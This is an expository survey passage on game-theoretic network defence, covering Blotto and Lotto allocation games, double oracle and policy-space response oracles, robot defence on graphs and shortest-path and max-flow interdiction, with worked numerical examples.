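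The proof splits payoffs that go up and down into a rising part and a falling part, one for each node. Suppose a player's four options pay 0, 1, 0 and 1 against some plan of the opponent. This sequence is the sum of a rising one, 0, 1, 1, 2, which goes to the first node, and a falling one, 0, 0, −1, −1, which goes to the second. Every unit added to the first node comes from the second, so the second node's payoff rises with the number of units on it. Pollatos and Kontogiannis then add terms that depend only on the opponent's allocation. These terms make each node's payoff fall as the opponent adds units there, and they sum to a constant across the two nodes, so they don't affect the player's choice.

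With two nodes there are very few allocations to list, so this difficulty comes from the conflicting interests, not the number of allocations. It is also a worst-case result, and many general-sum games are much easier. For example, if the defender has to pay for each guard, the two payoffs no longer add up to zero, but their sum depends only on the defender's allocation. Adding the defender's cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum again. The attacker can't influence that cost, so its best responses and the equilibria stay the same.

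Pollatos and Kontogiannis generalise this idea by giving each game a *rank*. They add the two players' payoffs and drop every term that depends on only one player's allocation. They write what remains as a sum of products, each multiplying a score for one player's allocation by a score for the other's. The rank is the smallest number of products needed. The game with paid guards has rank 0. If both sides also lose an amount proportional to the product of their units at one node, the rank is 1. If this happens at the same rate at all ten nodes, the rank is 9. For any fixed rank, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, although the degree of the polynomial may increase with the rank.

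Self-play gives a weaker guarantee in general-sum games. Low regret leads to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which neither side could gain by committing in advance to a fixed plan instead. The two sides' choices may be correlated, so the equilibrium may not give either side a strategy it can use on its own.

### Adding plans one at a time

The layered graph works because payoffs add up over nodes. *Double oracle* needs only a way to compute best responses, so it doesn't depend on this property. Researchers have also used it for robots that move over graphs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) traces the method to a 2003 paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum.

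The algorithm starts with a few plans for each side and solves the small game restricted to those plans. It then finds each side's best response to the opponent's mixed strategy from among all the plans in the full game. If either response improves on the current result, the algorithm adds it to the small game and repeats. If neither does, the solution of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

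The earlier game with one guard and three nodes worth 3, 2 and 1 shows how this works:

1. The defender can only guard the node worth 3 and the attacker can only hit it, so the loss is 0. The attacker's best response is to hit the node worth 2, and the algorithm adds that plan.
2. The attacker now always hits the node worth 2, for a loss of 2. The defender's best response is to guard that node, and the algorithm adds this plan too.
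3. Each side now has two plans. The defender guards the node worth 3 with probability 3/5, the attacker hits it with probability 2/5, and the expected loss is 6/5. Hitting the third node would gain the attacker only 1, and guarding it would raise the defender's loss to 12/5. Neither side can improve, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm found the equilibrium without adding the third node to either side's plans. In a finite game it always stops, because each round adds at least one new plan, but in the worst case it adds all of them. It saves the most work when an equilibrium uses few plans. It often saves less in Blotto. In a game with five units and three nodes that Lanier and colleagues tested, each player's equilibrium strategy used 12 of the 21 possible allocations.

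*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) apply the same loop to games in which a plan is a policy for a long series of decisions. There are far too many policies to search exactly, so reinforcement learning trains each new best response. Lanier and colleagues describe three repeated steps:

1. Estimate the payoff for every pairing of an attacker policy with a defender policy in the current pools.
2. Solve the resulting table of payoffs for an equilibrium.
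3. Train a new policy for each side against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and add it to that side's pool.

The loop stops when neither new policy does better than the current mixture. This doesn't prove that the mixture is an equilibrium, as it would in double oracle with exact best responses, because training may have missed a better response. Researchers have used PSRO to train pursuers and cyber-defenders, and this limitation applies to both.

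### When payoffs come from a simulator

In many security games, the only way to learn how one policy does against another is to run a simulator many times. Lanier and colleagues point out that these simulations can take up most of PSRO's running time. Solving the payoff table takes milliseconds, but two pools of 14 policies already have 196 pairings to simulate.

Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, simulates only some of these pairings and predicts the rest. A group of small neural networks learns to predict payoffs from every pairing simulated in this and earlier rounds. A prediction is treated as uncertain when the networks' outputs differ. The program then solves many slightly different versions of the game to estimate how often each policy appears in equilibrium. It scores each unsimulated pairing by multiplying the two policies' estimated probabilities by the uncertainty of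 the prediction. A small extra weight on every policy keeps the program from ignoring those that look useless at first. The program usually simulates the pairing with the highest score, but it picks 15% of pairings at random because the networks can fail to distinguish two policies that perform very differently.

The usual error bound doesn't suit this method. It says that if the largest error in the payoff table is τ, an equilibrium of the estimated game is at most 2τ away from equilibrium in the true game, in the sense that neither side can gain more than 2τ by switching. A single bad prediction makes this bound large, even if it concerns a policy that nobody plays. Lanier and colleagues instead weight the errors by the opponent's strategy. If the attacker plays policy j with probability q_j, and e_ij is the error in the defender's payoff from policy i against it, the defender can gain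 at most

2 × max_i Σ_j q_j |e_ij|

by switching, apart from any error in solving the table. Errors against policies that the attacker never plays are multiplied by zero.

To remove prediction error from the bound, the program only has to simulate pairings in which at least one policy is used in equilibrium. If the defender and attacker pools contain n_D and n_A policies, of which the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A, there are n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A such pairings. For two pools of 21 policies, that is 80 out of 441 if each side uses two policies. In the Blotto game, where each side uses 12, it is 360, so the program can skip far fewer simulations.

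Lanier and colleagues tested the method on that Blotto game, with different node values for the two players. Each method ran for twelve rounds of PSRO and could simulate about 5% of the payoff table per round. They measured exploitability as the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching, as a fraction of the payoff range, and averaged it over sixteen runs:

| Method | Simulated episodes | Final exploitability |
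|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.276 |
| Random choice, no learned predictions | 256 | 0.293 |
| Simulating every pairing | 784 | 0.045 |

The new method clearly beat the others with the same budget, but simulating every pairing did better still. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which reduced exploitability from 0.293 to 0.162 when added to choosing pairings at random. Choosing the pairings by score reduced it further to 0.082. Because the game has only 21 allocations per side, Lanier and colleagues could check each result against every possible deviation.

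They couldn't do this in the cyber-defence games. In CyGym, an attacker tries to take over computers in a network that the defender only partly observes. The test used six policies per side and started with 25 of the 36 pairings already simulated. The new method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more pairing, while random choice and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the remaining eleven. In a second game, the attacker tries to subvert AI agents in a network. The method again needed one more pairing, while a version that kept its predictions but chose pairings at random needed four. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the method had no advantage because the differences between policies were smaller than the simulation noise.

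These cyber-defence results measure exploitability only against the six or seven opposing policies in the pool. They show that the method saves simulations, but they don't establish that the resulting defences are safe, because a defence that no policy in the pool can exploit may still lose to an attacker outside the pool.

The error bounds have a similar limitation. On the synthetic games, the sharpest version was four to six times tighter than the usual bound, but its formula contains the errors e_ij, which can't be calculated without the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues conclude that an analyst could use such bounds without access to those payoffs, yet they also state in their analysis that the bounds can't serve as certificates. They offer a separate bound that an analyst can compute from simulations alone. In the Blotto game, it guaranteed an exploitability of at most about 0.52,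 when the actual figure was 0.062. Tightening the guarantee to 0.05 in one of the easier games would take 32,640 simulated episodes, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table at the original accuracy.

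## What changes when the nodes are connected?

The layered graph requires that payoffs add up over nodes and that players can send units to any node at once. In a connected network, either condition can fail.

### Chains and backups

Suppose a system has three nodes and each side has 60 units. As in General Lotto, each side must meet its budget only on average. If the nodes are separate and equally valuable, each side draws its amount at each node uniformly between 0 and 40, and the defender keeps half of the total value.

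Now suppose the nodes are pumping stations on a single pipeline, so the system fails if any one of them is captured. Game theorists call this a *weakest-link* objective. The defence for separate nodes no longer works, because it never puts more than 40 units on a node. An attacker can capture any station with 40 units and have 20 left.

The defender of a chain should put the same amount on every node, because the attacker can pick the weakest one and anything extra elsewhere is wasted. The attacker needs only one node, so it should put everything on that node. In equilibrium, the attacker picks a node at random and draws its amount uniformly between 0 and 120. The defender leaves the whole chain unguarded with probability 2/3. Otherwise it draws one amount uniformly from the same range and places that amount on each of the three nodes. The defender uses 180 units on average when it guards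 the chain, which it does a third of the time, so it uses 60 on average overall.

The chain survives with probability 1/6. If the defender places x₁, x₂ and x₃ units on the three nodes, the chain withstands this attack with probability at most (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/360. The total averages 60, so the defender can't do better than 1/6. The attacker can't push the probability below 1/6 either. The defender guards the chain in a third of plays, and in those plays an attack whose largest amount is y succeeds with probability at most y/120, which averages at most 1/2. The chain therefore survives at least half of the plays in which it is guarded, or at least 1/6 of all plays.

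Paarporn and Marden give the general result for a chain of n nodes, a defender with D units and an attacker with A units. The chain survives with probability D/(2nA) when D is less than nA, and 1 − nA/(2D) otherwise. The defender does exactly as well as it would in an ordinary Lotto game against an attacker with n times the budget. In the three-node chain, the defender needs 180 units for an even chance of survival and 900 for a 90% chance. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

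If the nodes are backup generators and the system runs as long as one of them works, the defender has a *best-shot* objective and the two sides swap strategies. The defender now concentrates on one node, and the attacker has to win all three.

| Three nodes, 60 units a side | Defender's strategy | Attacker's strategy | Result for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nodes | Draw between 0 and 40 at each node | Draw between 0 and 40 at each node | Keeps half of the value |
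| Chain | Guard all three equally, a third of the time | Hit one random node | Survives with probability 1/6 |
| Backups | Guard one random node | Hit all three equally, a third of the time | Survives with probability 5/6 |

The defender's chance of survival depends heavily on whether the budget limits every allocation or only the average. If the attacker can never use more than 60 units and ties go to the defender, a defender with 180 units can put 60 on each node of the chain and never lose. In the Lotto version, which limits only the average, the same 180 units give the defender only an even chance, because the attacker sometimes uses as many as 120.

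### Hitting one node or all of them

Real infrastructure often combines chains and backups. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies a defender protecting several systems, each of which is either a chain or a set of backups. The attacker wins by bringing down any one system. Each side pays for every unit it uses, with no fixed budget, and weighs the cost against what winning is worth to it.

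The game has many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs and the same distribution of units at each node. In each equilibrium, the attacker attacks at most one system. It attacks a single node if that system is a chain, and every node if the system is a set of backups. Kovenock and Roberson call this a stochastic guerrilla strategy. The defender knows that the attacker will leave most of its nodes alone, but not which ones.

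The same pattern appears when the attacker wants to split a network into pieces. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that the attacker targets one randomly chosen set of nodes whose loss would disconnect the network. The network would stay connected if any node in the set survived. In a ring of four nodes, each such set is a pair of opposite nodes.

All of this assumes that the side with more units at a node always wins it. Under the lottery rule, where more units only improve the odds, the attacker of a chain should spread its units across the nodes. If the defender has 20 units on each of three nodes, the chain survives a 60-unit attack on one node with probability 20/80, or 1/4. If the attacker sends 20 units to each node instead, that probability falls to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Kovenock and Roberson credit Clark and Konrad (2007) with showing that the attacker attacks every node under this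 rule.

People don't always attack as the theory predicts. In a 2010 experiment by Kovenock, Roberson and Roman Sheremeta, attackers facing a chain attacked a single random node more than 80% of the time under winner-takes-all, as predicted. Under the lottery rule, where the theory predicts an attack on every node, they attacked every node less than 30% of the time and a single random node almost 45% of the time.

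### When a captured node infects its neighbours

A computer virus can spread from one infected machine to the next, so a node's position matters as well as its value. Suppose a guarded node can't be infected, and an infection spreads to every unguarded node it can reach. In a star, where four outer nodes connect only to a central one, a single guard at the centre limits the loss to one node. If the guard is at an outer node instead, the infection can spread to the other four. On a ring of five nodes, the loss is four nodes wherever the guard is.

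An infection would reach only one of five unconnected nodes, even without a guard. But nodes can be worth more when they are connected, as computers usually are, and the star keeps them connected while giving the defender one place to stop an infection.

Goyal and Vigier (2014) study this choice in a model where the defender designs the network and then allocates its units, and the attacker sees the defence before responding. The lottery rule decides the contest at each node, so a defended node can still be captured. According to Kovenock and Roberson's summary, for a range of parameters the defender builds a star and puts all its units at the centre. The risk is that an attacker who captures the centre can reach every other node.

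Stars also appear in a model by Dziubiński and Goyal (2013) that has no contagion. The defender pays a fixed price to make a node invulnerable, and the attacker pays to destroy unprotected nodes. Whether a star with a protected centre is best depends on both prices. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), a separate owner decides how much to spend on each node's security. Together the owners spend too much, probably because protecting one node encourages the attacker to choose another.

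### Routes, majorities and edges

Paarporn and Marden survey objectives that lie between these extremes. In one, the defender has to keep at least one route open between two points, such as a sender and a receiver, by holding every node on it. The attacker therefore has to capture at least one node on every route.

The reasoning for chains and backups also applies to simple versions of this game. Suppose three separate routes have four nodes each. The defender should pick one route at random and put the same amount on each of its nodes. The attacker should pick one node at random on each route and put the same amount on all three. Raising the defence by one unit on each node takes four units of the defender's budget, and matching the increase takes three of the attacker's. With equal average budgets, the defender keeps a route open with probability 3/8. If each route had only three nodes,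 the probability would be 1/2. The defender's chance of keeping a route open rises with the number of routes and falls as they get longer.

Another objective is to win a majority of the nodes, as in an election decided by districts. This version of the game is much harder to solve, and Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have explicit equilibrium strategies only for three nodes. Work on larger cases, such as the US electoral college, uses algorithms. Other models reward the defender for keeping the network connected, keeping the average path short or saving as many edges as possible.

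### When units have to travel

So far, every unit could go straight to its node. Shishika, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game*, drop this assumption. Both sides have robots on a graph whose edges may be one-way, and a robot can cross at most one edge per step. At each step:

1. The defender sees where the attacker's robots are and moves its own.
2. The attacker sees the defender's new allocation and moves.
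3. The attacker wins if it has more robots than the defender at any node. Otherwise play continues.

Robots are never destroyed, and the defender wins by holding every node for as long as the game lasts. The attacker therefore wins by taking any one node, as in a weakest-link game. The attacker moves second, which is a pessimistic assumption for the defender, so a defence that works here also works if both sides move at once.

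A defender with enough robots to guard every node can still lose a node if the robots start in the wrong place. In one example, the defender has seven robots and the attacker has one, on a graph with seven nodes. The defender starts with four robots on node 1 and one each on nodes 2, 3 and 4. The attacker moves from node 4 to node 5, from which it can reach nodes 6 and 7. The defender can get a robot to either of these in time, but not to both, so the attacker takes the one left unguarded.

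To survive the next move, the defender needs at least as many robots at each node as the attacker could bring there in one step. If the attacker has y_j robots at node j, and each of them has d_j possible destinations (counting node j itself if robots may stay there), the defender needs d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ + … robots in total. This sum is largest when the attacker gathers all its robots at the node with the most destinations. If that node has d destinations and the attacker has A robots, the defender needs dA robots. Shishika and colleagues prove that if the defender has fewer, the attacker wins from any starting position, as long as robots can stay put at one or more nodes.

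If robots can move from any node to any other or stay where they are, d equals the number of nodes. A defender facing 60 robots on three nodes then needs 180, as in the chain with firm budgets, and can keep 60 at each node. Restricting movement reduces the number of robots the defender needs, because the attacker threatens fewer nodes at a time.

### Guarding a ring

In one example, three nodes form a ring, and robots can stay where they are or move one node clockwise. If the attacker's only robot is at node 1, it can be at node 1 or node 2 after its next move, so the defender needs a robot at each.

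If the attacker stays at node 1, the defender stays too. If the attacker moves to node 2, it next threatens nodes 2 and 3. The defender then moves one robot from node 1 to node 2 and the other from node 2 to node 3, so both threatened nodes are guarded again. The defender can repeat this forever. With only one robot, the defender would lose at once, because the attacker could see which of the two threatened nodes was unguarded.

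Shishika and colleagues prove that two defenders per attacker are enough to defend a ring of any length, provided the defender can survive the first move. On a ring of ten nodes, 120 robots can therefore hold off 60 indefinitely, while a defender who kept 60 robots at every node would need 600.

The defender in this game has no reason to randomise, because the attacker sees every move before replying. Randomising would help if both sides moved at once. With one robot each on the ring, the defender could guess whether the attacker would stay or move, and be right half the time. But it would have to guess again at every step, so its chance of surviving ten steps would be 1 in 1,024.

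### How many robots are enough?

On most graphs, dA robots aren't enough. Shishika and colleagues describe a five-node graph on which no robot has more than three destinations, yet three defending robots lose to one attacking robot. They lose because the defender has to prepare for the attacker's next position while still guarding against its current one. When the attacker is at node 1, the defender has to keep one robot at node 5. The attacker then moves to node 2 and threatens nodes 2, 3 and 4. The defender needs all three robots on those nodes, but the one at node 5 can't reach any of them in a single step.

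Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, solve the general problem by working backwards. They also let the defender choose its starting allocation after seeing the attacker's, and they allow some nodes to be unimportant, so that the defender has to hold only the key ones. Their method first assumes that the attacker keeps all its robots together:

1. For each node where the attacker might be, find every defender allocation that survives the attacker's next move.
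2. Discard any allocation from which the attacker has a move that leaves the defender unable to reach a surviving allocation in time.
3. Repeat the second step with the allocations that remain. Each repetition leaves only those that can survive one step longer.

If a repetition removes nothing, the defender can hold out forever from any remaining allocation. Guan and colleagues then find the smallest number of defenders that is enough wherever the attacker starts. The *critical resource ratio* is this number divided by the number of attackers. A defender at or above this ratio has a strategy that beats every attacker, and a defender below it loses to an attacker who plays well.

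On the three-node ring, the first step already gives the final answer of 2. On another three-node graph, the defender can survive the attacker's next move from node 1 with one well-placed robot, but needs three robots to hold out indefinitely.

We can assume that the attacker stays together because splitting up gives it no advantage here, even though splitting is central to Colonel Blotto. The defender can assign a separate team to each group of attackers, in proportion to the group's size. If a group of ten splits into four and six, its team splits in the same proportion, and each part follows its group. When two groups merge, their teams merge too, and the combined team is still safe because any weighted average of two safe allocations is safe.

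This argument treats robots as divisible, and fractions can matter. On one six-node graph, three defenders per attacker are too few to hold out for the two steps that Guan and colleagues test, but 3.5 are enough, and holding out forever takes four.

The method doesn't work on every graph. If one-way edges lead to a node that robots can't leave, the defender may have to send another robot there at every step to keep a neighbouring node guarded, so no finite number of robots is enough. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every node can be reached from every other. In their tests on graphs with two-way edges, the calculation always finished within as many rounds as there were nodes, but they have no proof that it always will.

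### Why one edge can make so much difference

Adding edges can raise or lower the number of robots the defender needs, because edges give the attacker more options but also help the defender's robots get back into position.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a ring of five nodes where robots have to move at every step. If each node has a single edge leading to the next, the defender always knows where the attacker will go, so one defending robot per attacking robot is enough. Making the edge between nodes 4 and 5 two-way raises the number needed to five.

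The defender needs five robots because the attacker can now shuttle between nodes 4 and 5. Whenever the attacker is at node 5, the defender needs one robot at node 4 and another at node 1 for the next move. If the attacker returns to node 4, the robot at node 1 is out of position. That robot reaches node 4 three steps later, just as the attacker arrives at node 5. Since the robot can't wait, it has to go round the ring again and is useful at node 4 only after eight steps in total. The attacker draws another robot away every two steps, so at any time four are out of position and a fifth is guarding node 4. Five robots are also enough, because they can circle the ring together and cover every node at every step.

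If robots can wait at node 3, a robot that was drawn away can pause there and be back at node 4 after four steps, and the ratio falls from five to three. Making the edge between nodes 3 and 4 two-way instead reduces the ratio to four. In all three graphs, no robot has more than two destinations, so the simple lower bound is still two.

There is also a general upper bound on the number of robots the defender needs. For each node, the defender can keep a patrol moving around the shortest loop through that node, with A robots at each node of the loop. A loop with L edges takes LA robots, and the total over all nodes is always enough. Where robots can stay at every node, each loop has length 1 and the bound is A robots per node. Guan and colleagues observed that on graphs with two-way edges the long-run ratio was always a whole number and never more than the number of nodes, but they haven't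 proved either pattern.

The researchers also tested the strategies with real robots at Georgia Tech. On a graph with five key nodes and two entry points, they calculated a ratio of four defenders per attacker, and eight defenders held off two attackers. When they removed one defender, the attackers broke through. In another test, four defenders kept watch on an intruder in a nine-room building. The intruder moved at random, so this mainly tested whether the robots could carry out the strategy. The evidence that the strategy also works against a clever intruder comes from the proof.

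*Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (2022) applies these movement rules to a game where the defender protects only the nodes on a given path. The attacker wins by outnumbering the defender at any of those nodes, and the defender has to move before it knows where the attacker will go.

### Equilibria for robots on a graph

When both sides move at once and try to win as many nodes as possible, they need mixed strategies again. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Game-Theoretic Robot Allocation on Graphs* (An and Zhou, 2023) computes an equilibrium for a single step of such a game. Both players know where all the robots are, and each chooses among the allocations it can reach by moving robots along one edge.

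They use double oracle, which expands a small game by repeatedly adding each side's best response. They find these responses by solving a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can solve it exactly given enough time. The whole-number variables indicate which side is ahead at each node. The model treats the robots as divisible, so an allocation gives the fraction of the force at each node.

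An and Zhou also allow three types of robot that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A cyber-security robot can stop a network-intrusion robot, which can disable a combat robot, which can destroy a cyber-security robot. Robots of the same type cancel each other first. In most of their tests, one robot then cancels two of the type it beats. With four types, the winner at a node can depend on the order in which the types fight, so they left that case for later work.

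The running time grows quickly even on very small graphs:

| Robot types | Graph | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three nodes, three one-way edges | 4.2 seconds |
| Three | Three nodes, three one-way edges | 54 minutes |
| Three | Five nodes, eight one-way edges | 3.2 hours |

These times are for a slightly modified game. Winner-takes-all payoffs jump as soon as one side gets ahead, so An and Zhou count a small lead as a partial win. In the game with one robot type, a full win at a node requires a lead of at least a quarter of a full force, and half that lead counts as half a win. The computed strategies are therefore equilibria of this modified game, where narrow leads are worth much less than under the usual rule.

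Making the rule sharper takes much more computing time. An and Zhou tested a graph with edges between all three nodes, where they expected neither side to have an advantage and the value to be zero. With the quarter-force threshold, the calculation took 46 minutes and gave zero. With a threshold of one-sixteenth, it took 26 hours. With three-quarters, it took only four minutes but gave the wrong value.

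The best evidence that the solutions are equilibria is that the two players' guarantees reached the same value, after about 20 rounds of double oracle with one robot type and 40 with three. An and Zhou also replaced between 20% and 100% of one player's strategy with random plans and let the opponent respond. The altered strategies did worse, but this is a much weaker test, because a strategy can do better than randomly altered versions of itself without being part of an equilibrium.

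Starting positions can matter as much as the number of robots. In the three-type game on three nodes with one-way edges, both players have the same number of each type of robot, but one is expected to finish about half a node behind. The game would be even if robots could move to any node. A player may therefore want to accept a worse result now to be in a better position for the next step, but a method that solves one step at a time can't account for this. For this reason, An and Zhou trained their later planners over many steps.

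## What is the best plan when one side moves first?

A defender can move guards every day, but a fence or a buried power line stays where it is, so an attacker can study it before acting. The defender then needs a plan that still works after the attacker has seen it. Game theorists call this situation a *Stackelberg game*, in which the *leader* (here, the defender) commits first, and the *follower* sees the commitment and plays a best response.

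Much of the work on such games in networks concerns interdiction. The *interdictor*, who delays or removes edges, can be either the attacker or the defender. Cormican (1995) gives two uses for a single model: reducing imports of illegal drugs, where the interdictor is the defender, and planning air attacks on an enemy's supply lines, where the interdictor is the attacker.

### Cutting the flow

*Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) traces the best-known theorem about network flow to a 1955 study of how to interdict the Soviet railways that would have carried supplies into eastern Europe in a war with the West. If the nodes are divided into two groups, one containing the starting point s and the other the destination t, the edges leading from the first group to the second form a *cut*. According to the theorem, the most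 traffic that can flow from s to t equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

In Kevin Wood's 1993 model, the interdictor removes edges to make this maximum flow as small as possible. Against smugglers, the interdictor is the defender and the smugglers are the attackers. Wood's integer program chooses a cut and which of its edges to remove, so that the edges left in the cut have as little total capacity as possible.

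The best cut to attack isn't always the narrowest. Suppose two roads from s to a junction a can each carry 10 trucks an hour, and three roads from a to t can each carry 4. The three smaller roads form the narrowest cut, with a capacity of 12. An interdictor who removes two of them leaves a flow of 4 trucks an hour, while removing both of the larger roads stops the traffic completely.

The problem is NP-hard even if every edge takes the same resources to remove, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

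### Making the shortest path longer

*Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) models an opponent who wants the lowest-cost route from s to t and an interdictor who tries to raise that minimum cost. Here too, the interdictor can be the attacker or the defender. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applies the model to terrorists who delay traffic on a road network, so the interdictor is the attacker. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026), the interdictor is a government that sets up checkpoints against smugglers. In this version, the smugglers have to predict the edge costs.

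Each edge e has a cost c_e, and interdicting it adds a delay d_e. Let x_e be 1 if the interdictor chooses edge e and 0 otherwise, and let B be the number of edges the budget allows. The interdictor solves

max over x of min over paths P from s to t of Σ_{e in P} (c_e + d_e x_e),

where the x_e add up to at most B.

A standard solver can't handle this problem directly, because the outer problem maximises the same quantity that the inner problem minimises. The inner problem, finding a shortest path, is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem, so replacing the inner problem with its dual turns the whole into a single maximisation.

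The dual of the shortest-path problem has a number π_i for each node i. With this substitution, the interdictor's problem becomes a single mixed-integer program:

- Maximise π_t.
- Set π_s = 0.
- For every edge from i to j, require π_j − π_i ≤ c_ij + d_ij x_ij.
- Require the x_ij to add up to at most B.
- Require each x_ij to be 0 or 1.

The numbers π_i measure distance from the start, so π_s is zero. Each edge constraint prevents this distance from growing by more than the edge's length across that edge. Adding these constraints along any path shows that π_t can't exceed the length of that path, so it can't exceed the length of the shortest one. Maximising π_t makes it equal to that length. Interdicting an edge loosens its constraint by d_ij. The last two constraints keep the interdictor within budget and require each edge to be interdicted fully or not at all.

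You can picture the network as pieces of string, which are the edges, tied together at knots, which are the nodes. If you pull s and t apart until a line of string goes taut, the distance between them is the length of the shortest path. The interdictor can replace a limited number of pieces with longer ones.

### Why the best single road can be the wrong start

Suppose two parallel roads lead from s to a, each with a cost of 1 and a possible delay of 10. A single road leads from a to t, with a cost of 1 and a possible delay of 2. The interdictor can delay two roads.

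| Roads delayed | Length of the shortest path |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One parallel road | 2 |
| The last road | 4 |
| The last road and one parallel road | 4 |
| Both parallel roads | 12 |

A greedy heuristic delays whichever road adds most to the route's length at each step. It starts with the last road, because delaying one parallel road has no effect while the other is clear. This brings the length to 4, and the one remaining choice can't increase it. The best plan delays both parallel roads and reaches 12. If each parallel road could be delayed by 1,000 instead of 10, the greedy plan would still reach only 4 while the best plan would reach 1,002, so the gap between them has no upper limit.

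The mixed-integer program avoids the mistake because it optimizes over all three roads together. Its constraints are π_a ≤ 1 + 10x₁, π_a ≤ 1 + 10x₂, π_t ≤ π_a + 1 + 2x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2. π_a can exceed 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, which gives π_a = 11 and π_t = 12.

The example also shows what is wrong with priority lists. With a budget of one, the interdictor should delay the last road, but with a budget of two, it should delay the other two roads instead. No ranking of the roads gives the right answer for both budgets. Brown and colleagues make this objection to the military practice of ranking assets and defending them in order. They compare it to a town placing bomb-disposal trucks, where a single truck should be in the centre but two trucks should be in two other places.

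### Solving larger networks

A computer can evaluate any one plan quickly by finding a shortest path, but there are too many plans to check them all. For example, there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 edges out of 200. Shortest-path interdiction is also NP-hard.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs usually start by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This gives an optimistic bound, which the solver tightens by fixing variables at 0 or 1 and solving again. In the three-road example with a budget of one, the solver can apply half the delay to each parallel road and get a length of 7, although the best actual plan reaches only 4. With delays of 1,000, the bound would rise to 502, while the best actual plan would still reach only 4. Bounds this loose rule out few plans, so the solver must search through many more.

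*Benders decomposition* reduces the work by splitting the problem in two. A master problem chooses the edges to interdict but contains only a short list of the opponent's paths. A subproblem then finds the shortest path under the chosen plan and adds it to the list. In the three-road example with a budget of two, this takes three rounds:

1. With no roads delayed, the shortest path uses one of the parallel roads and has length 2. The master problem contains only this path, so its best plan delays both roads on it, for a supposed length of 14.
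2. Under this plan, the opponent takes the other parallel road, and the true length is 4. The subproblem adds the new path to the list. The best plan against both paths delays the two parallel roads, for a supposed length of 12.
3. The shortest path under this plan does have length 12, so no plan can do better and the method stops.

The master problem gives an upper bound, because leaving out paths can only improve the interdictor's apparent result. Each subproblem gives the true length for one plan, which is a lower bound on the best achievable length. Double oracle builds its small game in much the same way, but in interdiction the opponent sees the plan, so the interdictor chooses a single plan instead of a mixed strategy.

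Israeli and Wood made the method faster with extra constraints they called *supervalid inequalities*. Suppose the opponent's best path under some plan has length 4. Any better plan must make that path longer, so it must delay at least one road on the path that the earlier plan left clear. In the second round above, the only useful choice is the other parallel road, since the last road was already delayed. Such a constraint can exclude an optimal plan only if the program has already found an equally good one. In their tests, decomposition was orders of magnitude faster than giving the whole mixed-integer program to a solver. Researchers also use such exact solutions to judge learned interdiction planners.

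### Hiding the plan

An interdictor whose choices stay secret can do better by randomising. In the three-road example with a budget of one, suppose the interdictor tosses a coin to decide which parallel road to delay. The opponent knows about the coin toss but not its result. Either route has an expected length of 7, compared with 4 under the best visible plan.

This is the same figure that the solver got by delaying each parallel road by half. The results match because, if the opponent knows only the probabilities and cares about expected length, half a delay on a road has the same effect as a full delay with probability 1/2. The fractional problem therefore gives the exact solution when the interdictor can hide its choice, though it gives only a bound when the plan is visible. It's also a linear program, so secrecy makes the problem easier to solve as well as improving the result. With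 a budget of two, secrecy doesn't improve the result here, because delaying both parallel roads gives 12 either way.

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) studies a game between drug smugglers and the US and allied forces trying to stop them. A smuggler, the attacker, picks a path through the network, and an inspector, the defender, sets up on one edge. If the path includes the inspector's edge e, the inspector detects the smuggler with a known probability p_e. Both sides randomise, and neither sees the other's choice.

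If the inspector is at edge e with probability q_e, a smuggler's chance of detection is the sum of p_e q_e along the path. The inspector chooses the probabilities q_e to make the smallest such sum over all paths as large as possible. This is shortest-path interdiction again, with p_e q_e as the length of each edge and probabilities in place of the yes-or-no variables. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood show that network-flow methods find the optimal strategies in polynomial time.

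Each edge is given a capacity of 1/p_e, where p_e is the chance of detection on that edge, so edges where detection is harder have larger capacities. The value of the game is 1 divided by the maximum flow, and the inspector should choose among the edges of the minimum cut with probabilities proportional to their capacities. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.5 on each of the two parallel roads and 0.2 on the last road. The capacities are then 2, 2 and 5, and the minimum cut consists of the two parallel roads, with a total capacity of 4. The inspector therefore picks one of them by a coin toss and catches the smuggler with probability 1/4. Always inspecting the last road would catch the smuggler with probability only 0.2, even though every smuggler has to use it.

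Brown and colleagues give a more realistic example from the US border near Yuma, Arizona. Their infiltrator has to escape detection on every edge of a route. The chance of this is the product of the chances on the separate edges, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The defender's problem therefore also becomes one of making a shortest path longer. These were the estimated chances of catching the infiltrator:

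| Defences | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| No improvements | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, an observation post, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible | 0.07 |
| The same with a second checkpoint | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | 0.60 |

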